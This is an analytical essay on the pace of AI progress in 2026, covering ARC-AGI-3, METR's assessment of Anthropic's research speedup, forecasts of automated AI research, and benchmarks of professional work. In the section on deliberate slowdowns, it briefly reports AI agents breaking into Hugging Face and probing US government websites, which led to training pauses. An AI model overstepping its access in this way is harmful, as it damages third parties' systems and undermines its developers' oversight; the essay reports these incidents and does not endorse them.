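### What Astra knew beforehand

Chollet's definition also accounts for priors, the knowledge a system starts with, which the ARC-AGI-3 score can't measure. The foundation thinks developers' models had already been trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. In one check, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, millions of times.

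The ARC Prize Foundation made it harder to practice for ARC-AGI-3 by publishing only 25 games and making the private ones different. It can't stop a developer from generating thousands of unfamiliar games for practice, and Astra's results don't show how much of this practice it had. If it had a great deal, it learned each new game quickly partly because it had already practiced similar games for the equivalent of many lifetimes. The human testers also brought decades of experience, so we can't strictly compare what Astra and the testers knew beforehand.

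*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another objection, that tests built on Chollet's definition, like these games, may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's result isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while real work often has neither.

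Still, Astra needed only a few moves to work out rules it couldn't have memorised, which no leading model could do in March. This is a large improvement in learning from experience within a task. By contrast, Epoch AI found steady progress on WeirdML, where models get five attempts. But it published that finding in April 2026, before the two models responsible for most of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came out, so the results may not conflict.

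TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%. That would be a big advance if it used the standard harness, but a negligible one if it used the adapter. Either way, ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to saturated, at least with the adapter, in about six months, faster than any of the newer tests discussed earlier.

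### Whether one skill speeds up the next

One argument that general knowledge makes each new skill easier to learn is that models good at one benchmark are usually good at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured this pattern with a method psychologists use for human intelligence tests. Across 19 language models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. In people, a single factor typically explains 40% to 60%.

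But if developers improve their models in every field at once, a common factor can appear without any transfer between skills, and so can the similar trends that METR found in different fields. Krakauer also points out that the models learned from overlapping collections of internet text.

The common factor may be weakening, too. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Some of the later models seem better at long chains of reasoning, and others at recalling facts. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning improves particular skills rather than all of them. The evidence is thin, though, because the later group has only four models.

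*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer more directly, by measuring how models trained in mathematics perform in other fields. Among more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning, most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, and found that transfer depended on the training method. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability. The experiment measured scores, not whether learning mathematics reduced the number of examples a model would then need to learn chemistry.

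The ARC-AGI-3 paper is more sceptical. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and training can use exact feedback on whether answers are right, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. A handcrafted strategy raised Opus 4.6 to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another. That strategy came from people who had seen some of the public games, so its failure reflects their work more than how the model learns. Astra later solved nearly all the private games without a strategy made for them, which weakens the paper's argument, at least for small worlds with strict rules.

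Models can also learn a new skill from material in the prompt, without further training. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a dictionary and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all of this kind of improvement came from the translated sentences in the book rather than its explanations of grammar. The model needed few examples because it already knew many other languages. This benefit of general knowledge should be largest for skills that resemble ones the model already has.

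### Learning that lasts

A model that has learned Kalamang from a prompt no longer knows it when the conversation ends, because its internal numbers, called weights, haven't changed. Continual learning would let a deployed AI system retain what it learns, just as an employee who learned something on Monday still knows it on Friday.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers AI's inability to learn on the job the main obstacle to its doing most office work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he writes that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake, writing down what went wrong, and having the next student try to play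 from the notes. He argues that no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

The analogy is strong for skills that people can't fully put into words, the tacit knowledge that Hugh-Jones also emphasises. It is much weaker for knowledge that fits in a document, such as the layout of a company's files or a client's preferences. By 2026, AI systems had become good at writing and using such documents. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a shorthand for recording the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote tools for each game, starting with a program to find routes through a maze and then adding others for combat and moving guards.

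One model's notes can also help another. The software company Agno, in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals as it played. The smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. The method in Patel's saxophone lesson worked here, but this is an easy case. The second model played the same games, whose rules never change, so a manual can contain the whole solution. The foundation had already shown that a program can get 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. To show that the smaller model had learned a skill, Agno would have to test it on new games.

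Changing a model's weights would be closer to how people learn. Entrants in the ARC Prize competitions do this on a small scale with test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on the few examples in a puzzle before answering it. In 2024 the technique scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC benchmark. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won the contest on the second benchmark with a score of 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these benchmarks, systems that learn this way can outperform models that rely on what they learned in advance.

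Keeping such changes for months is much harder. Training on new material can overwrite older skills, as happened to the models that Huan and colleagues trained by imitation. A developer would also have to check a model that changes every day, and decide whether what it learned at one company may be used at another. Notes avoid these problems because people can read, correct and delete them. But the model has to find the right note and work out again how to apply it, so it doesn't become fluent with practice.

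ARC-AGI-3 can't show how serious this weakness is, because each of its games takes a person about twenty minutes at most. A better test would give an AI system and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improves. The model's weights would stay fixed, but it could keep adding to its notes. If the AI system stops improving after a week while the employee keeps getting better, Patel is right about the size of the obstacle.

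Patel put even odds on AI being able to learn any kind of office work on the job as easily as a person by 2032. He expects a sudden jump once that happens, because copies of one model working in many jobs could pool what they learn. Progress across professions could then speed up sharply without any change in the trends that benchmarks measure today.

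## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If AI first became good at AI research, it could match human skills in many professions sooner, without learning each one on the job. The compounding view depends on that step. Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence about it came from AI companies' reports about themselves. The best outside evidence is METR's investigation of one company, Anthropic, published on 5 November.

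### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup came from AI. They held about fifteen interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficient training had become. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

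METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic published a lower figure of 1.7 with its model Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

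The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no speedup, to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that there was some disagreement within the team, though most members accepted the doubling.

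METR rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the current speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Better data, more staff or a good human idea could also have helped.

If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The uncertainty is large. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one and AI caused half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.15 times as fast. If the pace were 3 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, that figure would be 2.6.

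Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". METR found no shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

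### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's conclusions depended on it. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

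That is a plausible reason, but outsiders need exactly these figures. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress, for instance, would do most to settle whether Tadepalli's conditions for a self-sustaining loop hold. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup are missing too. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full report. Readers can see how much faster the scores rose, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause.

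METR didn't see everything either. According to thezvi, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Any bias in Anthropic's figure could run in either direction. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But fast progress also brings the company closer to the thresholds in its safety policy, which gives it a reason to report a low figure.

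### A doubling that the public index doesn't show

Epoch AI still describes the industry's best public ECI score as rising in a straight line. METR's result can also be true, because Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any developer, while METR tracked Anthropic's models, including three that the public can't use.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, for which it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the 1.9 comes from a poor baseline and the doubling is overstated. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their earlier gains were inflated, the 1.4 is too low, and the doubling still holds.

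Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Todd raised this possibility in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Catching up should be easier than leading, because developers can copy methods that a rival has already shown to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer normally improves by 14 points a year and Anthropic starts 8 points behind the leader. If Anthropic draws level in a year, it gains 22 points, almost 1.6 times its usual rate, while the industry's best score still rises by 14.

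The indices may also differ in content. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's AECI contains more coding and long tasks that a model performs as an agent, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's ECI. If so, the AECI is the better guide to skills that matter for AI research, and the ECI may better show whether those skills carry over to other work.

OpenAI, which also uses AI heavily in its research, has reported a much smaller change. Since August 2025, leading models have improved only about a sixth faster on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI than on Epoch's version.

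Anthropic can't still be catching up once it leads, and its unreleased models will eventually come out. If its models started level with the best public ones and then improved by 27 points a year, 1.9 times the 14 points a year of Epoch's straight line, they would be about 6 points above that line after six months. That gap would be visible over several releases. If Anthropic releases its newest models and the public score stays on the line, the doubling probably came from catching up or from the tests Anthropic chose.

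### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI could make researchers much more productive without speeding up progress by much. In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimated that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because researchers also need chips for experiments and training, and AI assistance doesn't supply those.

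Todd's two numbers suggest a rough rule:

pace of progress = (productivity)^0.39

since 1.6^0.39 is about 1.2. The rule assumes that the exponent stays the same however productive researchers become, which nobody has shown. Applied to the gains that Anthropic's own staff have reported, it gives the following.

| Model that staff were using in 2026 | Self-reported productivity | Pace of progress under the rule |
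|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 2.5-fold (mean) | 1.4-fold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring | 4-fold (geometric mean) | 1.7-fold |
| Claude Mythos 5, a few months before October | about 6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Best internal model, October | about 12-fold | 2.6-fold |

Anthropic made a similar estimate itself: a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

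The self-reports are probably too high. METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service. METR considers it very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

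Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain by imagining a company without AI whose technical employees can do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, reading and thinking. Anthropic's productivity is fourfold only if it would be indifferent between that arrangement and its actual AI tools. A programmer who produces code four times as fast but still spends half the day in meetings gains much less than that. Redwood Research thought a fourfold gain by this definition very unlikely at the time.

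Cotra works backward, asking how productive researchers must be if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. Since training compute is growing no faster than before, better methods must account for the entire increase. Methods must now improve three times as fast if they used to contribute half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute two thirds.

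Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments is growing as before, making progress on methods three times as fast requires a ninefold gain in labour (3²). Because the size of the speedup is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help to keep up the pace. She estimates a total gain in labour of perhaps tenfold, but this is very uncertain.

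Cotra notes how close this is to the 12-fold gain that staff report, though the polls are so weak that the match is only modest support. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers now do ten days' work in a day could use her argument to doubt METR's doubling, or to doubt that AI caused most of it. A smaller speedup would require a smaller productivity gain. By the rule from Todd's figures, a gain of about fourfold could make progress 1.7 times as fast.

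### What the companies measure

Anthropic has published several other measures, most of which track the amount of work done rather than progress. Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. No outsider has audited these figures.

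One of Anthropic's tests is closer to research: each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If Anthropic could speed up its real training runs that much, it could fit 52 times as much training on the same chips. But the test code presumably has far more room for improvement than code the company's engineers have spent years optimising.

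Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

This share is hard to reconcile with the polls. Suppose AI took over 26% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and needed no human time at all. If nothing else changed, people would finish 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. For a 12-fold gain, AI would also have to make people about nine times as fast at the remaining 74%. The share may have grown between August and October, but the polls still imply a very large gain on work that people lead.

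OpenAI reports how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Their success rates on tasks of several hours at least doubled between March and October 2026. These rates are easier to interpret than Anthropic's figure for the share of work led by AI, because each task has a stated length and the agent either succeeds or fails. But they don't measure time saved. An agent that still fails on more than half its tasks may save very little time if someone has to check every result.

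The two companies' figures cannot be converted into each other. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, which suggests it doesn't consider its current agents to be one.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

AI can double the pace of progress without starting a self-sustaining loop. Such a loop requires r > 1, which Cunningham and colleagues expressed in September 2026 as a gain of at least 15% in research productivity for each additional point on the ECI. They estimated a gain of about 9%, so by their estimate the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

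The newer polls allow a rough check. Between February and October 2026, the average self-reported productivity gain rose from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, a 4.8-fold increase. If Anthropic's models were improving by 14 points a year, they gained about 9 points in those eight months, and productivity rose by 18% per point, which is above the threshold. If they were improving twice as fast, they gained about 19 points, and productivity rose by only 9% per point. These figures would be too high if staff exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic, though a constant exaggeration would cancel out.

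In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw a more worrying conclusion from METR's result. They argue that each ECI point must recently have been multiplying productivity by more than the one before. If that continued, we would soon pass Cunningham's threshold, even if the average over 2026 was below it.

There are too few public estimates to tell whether AI's contribution to the pace of progress is growing by a fixed amount or a fixed multiple. Todd's figures are 1.2 for spring 2026 and 1.7 for November 2026, where 1 is the pace without AI. If AI adds another 0.5 every six months, progress will be 2.2 times as fast as without AI in May 2027 and 2.7 times as fast in November 2027. If its contribution instead keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, progress will be about 3.5 times as fast in May and 9.6 times as fast in November. The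 two estimates fit both patterns equally well, and they come from different people using different methods.

### What the November report overtook

Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less certain in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

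Benzinga (2026) noted another weakness in the August report. Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests of research ability were starting to saturate, so they no longer showed improvements in the models.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. One of its thresholds, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. That isn't certain, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it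 plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed a separate early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Two explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview also look weaker, because Anthropic's later models continued the fast pace and METR found no faster growth in training compute behind it. Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the gain might be temporary if Anthropic had used more compute than usual.

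Todd's estimate that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast may have been right in spring but since gone out of date. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate is well above that, though the bottom of its range is not. METR's own researchers had also thought a large acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growth in compute.

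### A forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

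They used several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
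| Use a simple model of a self-sustaining software loop | some time in 2027 |
| Run their own full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Only the last two methods include further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so the others would still reach 2027 or 2028 if the pace stayed the same.

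The methods give fairly similar dates, but they aren't independent. Most use Anthropic's internal data, METR's estimate or both, so a single error could shift several dates at once. The exponential extension of the polls, which gives the latest date, also depends on the least reliable evidence. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

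Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Keeping only the few runs in which it did treats METR's estimate as fact. If METR were instead five times as likely to report such a result if it were true as if it were false, the report would raise a 4% chance to about 17%. To be confident of the speedup, the forecasters must either trust METR's evidence much more than that or have stopped trusting their old model. They investigate why the model was wrong but haven't reached a firm answer.

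Others have drawn similar conclusions. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away, and Todd's extension of Anthropic's automation data projects that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. METR itself is more cautious, warning that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It also warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, unlike those that require research taste.

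A commenter on Todd's spring essay had already questioned whether skill at shorter tasks leads to this kind of judgement. Getting good at features that take several weeks doesn't by itself make a junior programmer able to plan and direct a very large software project over several years. If AI research works the same way, AI could automate most of the hours of work while people still make the decisions that determine how fast the research goes.

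### Deliberate slowdowns

The November forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Developers paused some work in 2026, but not for long. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. By November there were reports of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so either training had resumed or that model was already well advanced when the pause began.

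Pauses like these hardly affect the trends. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress across the whole industry amounts to about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

A longer slowdown would need rivals to cooperate. In June, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its head, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. METR was inside Anthropic at the time, and the last of the three unreleased models finished training after Amodei's call.

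If developers agreed to halve the pace of progress from January 2027, a milestone otherwise due that September would arrive in May 2028. The delay would be longer if the slower pace also held back the AI tools that now speed up research.

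## What this implies for matching human skills at work

Every rate of progress discussed so far describes test scores or AI research, which cover a small part of people's work. To estimate from these rates when AI will match an accountant or a nurse, we also need to decide what counts as matching. People use at least four standards, and AI can meet one years before another.

### Four standards of "matched"

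The loosest standard for matching a skill is that AI's average score on a test equals that of human experts. A stricter standard is reliability, meaning that AI succeeds at some high rate, such as 99%, on the tasks an employer would trust an expert to do unchecked. An even stricter standard is doing the whole job, which includes working out what a vague request means, choosing what to do first and dealing with whatever goes wrong. The last standard is cost, meaning that AI does the work for less than a person would, after counting the time people spend checking and correcting it. AI doesn't have to meet these standards in order. For example, it can be worth using on tasks it fails half the time, if the failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

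Software engineering has the best data on all four. Models had saturated SWE-bench by 2025. Late that year, their 50% time horizon reached almost five hours, and by spring 2026 their 80% horizon reached about four hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar and points out that there is no data for 95% or 99%.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long AI might take to reach the higher success rates. METR's 2025 comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, puts the curve's average slope at about 0.6. With that slope, the 99% time horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 7.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI will reach 99% on tasks of a given length about two and a half years after it reaches 50%. The shallower slope calculated earlier for Opus 4.5 gives nearly four years. Toby Ord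 has proposed a different curve, which assumes a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task and gives about two years. All these estimates go far beyond the measured range, so they show only that the delay could plausibly be several years.

Software engineers also do a lot of work that no benchmark covers, and AI has not met the whole-job standard in software engineering. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

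Whether that is good enough to save money depends mostly on checking. If a person needs T hours for a task, the AI succeeds with probability p and checking takes v hours, then delegating the task saves on average

p · T − v

hours, assuming that the person starts from scratch after a failure. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, p · T is about 1.4 hours. A half-hour check leaves a saving of 53 minutes, but a check of an hour and a half wipes it out. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

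The agents are also expensive. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI presumably pays less. But in a survey of 101 staff, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team for three months to keep the agents. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, each does about 1.7 times as much work.

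In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Both polls' questions were hypothetical, but the second poll suggests that AI may already be a more useful assistant than a competent engineer, even though it still fails at most of the longer tasks an engineer would do alone.

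### How far apart the domains are

METR's 2025 comparison examined whether time horizons were growing only in software. METR took nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people, and converted models' published scores into time horizons. Where it had only one overall score per model, it assumed a slope of 0.6, so some of the results are very approximate.

On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

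When the horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, a large gap between them is a fixed delay. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling, which is consistent with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. If the shorter horizon grows more slowly, the gap keeps widening. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 8-fold.

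Part of the gap in computer use may have had little to do with thinking. On OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, 75% of the failures its designers examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Developers can fix a fault like that quickly, and Margondai and colleagues cite OSWorld as a benchmark on which people's advantage has since been shrinking. They also cite the Stanford AI Index of 2026, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Digital skills that were far behind in 2025 have therefore been catching up, while physical skills remain far behind.

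In some kinds of work, the length of a task barely predicts how hard it is for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because longer videos don't make the questions much harder. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant link between the price of a job and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

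The larger weakness is the choice of domains. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. Its new November 2026 suite concentrates on abilities needed for AI research, so it doesn't fill that gap.

### Why skills with checkable answers come first

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answers, so Marcus expects the techniques behind the recent gains to work best in coding and mathematics. Automatic checking also makes a skill easy to test. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, and therefore easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. As a result, benchmarks overrepresent the skills that AI learns fastest.

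Automatic checks also help after training. An agent that succeeds on 46% of attempts can try a task four times and keep a result that passes. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 91% of the time (1 − 0.54⁴). In practice the figure would be lower, because a model often repeats its mistakes. Without an automatic check, someone has to read all four results and pick one. A lawyer's advice or a manager's decision may not prove right or wrong for years, so AI gets less training in these skills and gains less from repeated attempts.

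OpenAI's breakdown by type of work doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Between August and October 2026, its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis, but only 43% of work on research infrastructure. They did worst at writing the software that runs finished models, even though code is easier to check than a status report. But communication tasks may be shorter, and a mediocre report is easier to accept than a program that runs too slowly. Real code also has to work inside a large existing system, which benchmark problems seldom require.

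In the breakdown, the agents succeeded only 29% of the time at creating environments for training and evaluating models. This matters for other professions because developers need such environments to teach AI skills that have no ready-made way to check the results. So for now, people have to do much of the work of extending training to new fields.

### Tests built from professional work

Several tests now use tasks taken from real occupations. In medicine, Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Nori and colleagues (2025) in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 doctors who tried the cases averaged 20%, so the AI system far surpassed them by test score.

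But the doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues, which any doctor facing such a case would do. The journal also publishes these cases because they are unusual. The study shows that AI is very good at solving diagnostic puzzles from a written record, but not how often it would be right about ordinary patients or whether it would collect the right information from them.

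OpenAI's GDPval is much broader, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task requires a finished piece of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

That was close to matching the experts, but not quite, because the figure includes ties. If AI and the experts were equally good and a fifth of the comparisons ended in ties, AI would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. Because the graders often disagreed with each other, Margondai and colleagues put less weight on the score itself than on its trend, which roughly tripled from the 2024 models to the 2025 models. The result is also more than a year old, and at the current pace leading models have gained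 at least 14 ECI points since then.

GDPval led to a widely repeated claim that AI does professional work about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people. Margondai and colleagues point out that the claim counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the time people spend describing the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of their work. By the formula above, checking alone can cancel the saving.

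More recent figures come from the Vals Index, which combines finance, coding, legal and tax tasks and weights each sector by its share of the American economy. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives scores of 68.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 67.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Only weeks earlier, Astra had scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Astra's two scores aren't on the same scale, but they show that a model can answer almost every problem on a research mathematics test and still fail many ordinary office tasks. The Vals scores come without a human comparison, so they don't show whether AI has matched accountants or lawyers.

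Whether AI agents or human experts do better can depend on how much time they have. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Developers have long since replaced those models, and METR's time horizons suggest that people now need well over two hours to pull ahead.

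Jobs also consist of many tasks that depend on each other. Coey's *On Jaggedness* applies the O-ring model from economics, in which the chance of completing a job with several sequential steps is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a job consisted of launching a training run, monitoring it, and writing software to run the finished model. With OpenAI's success rates for these tasks, an agent would complete the job about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25), even though it succeeds at monitoring 79% of the time.

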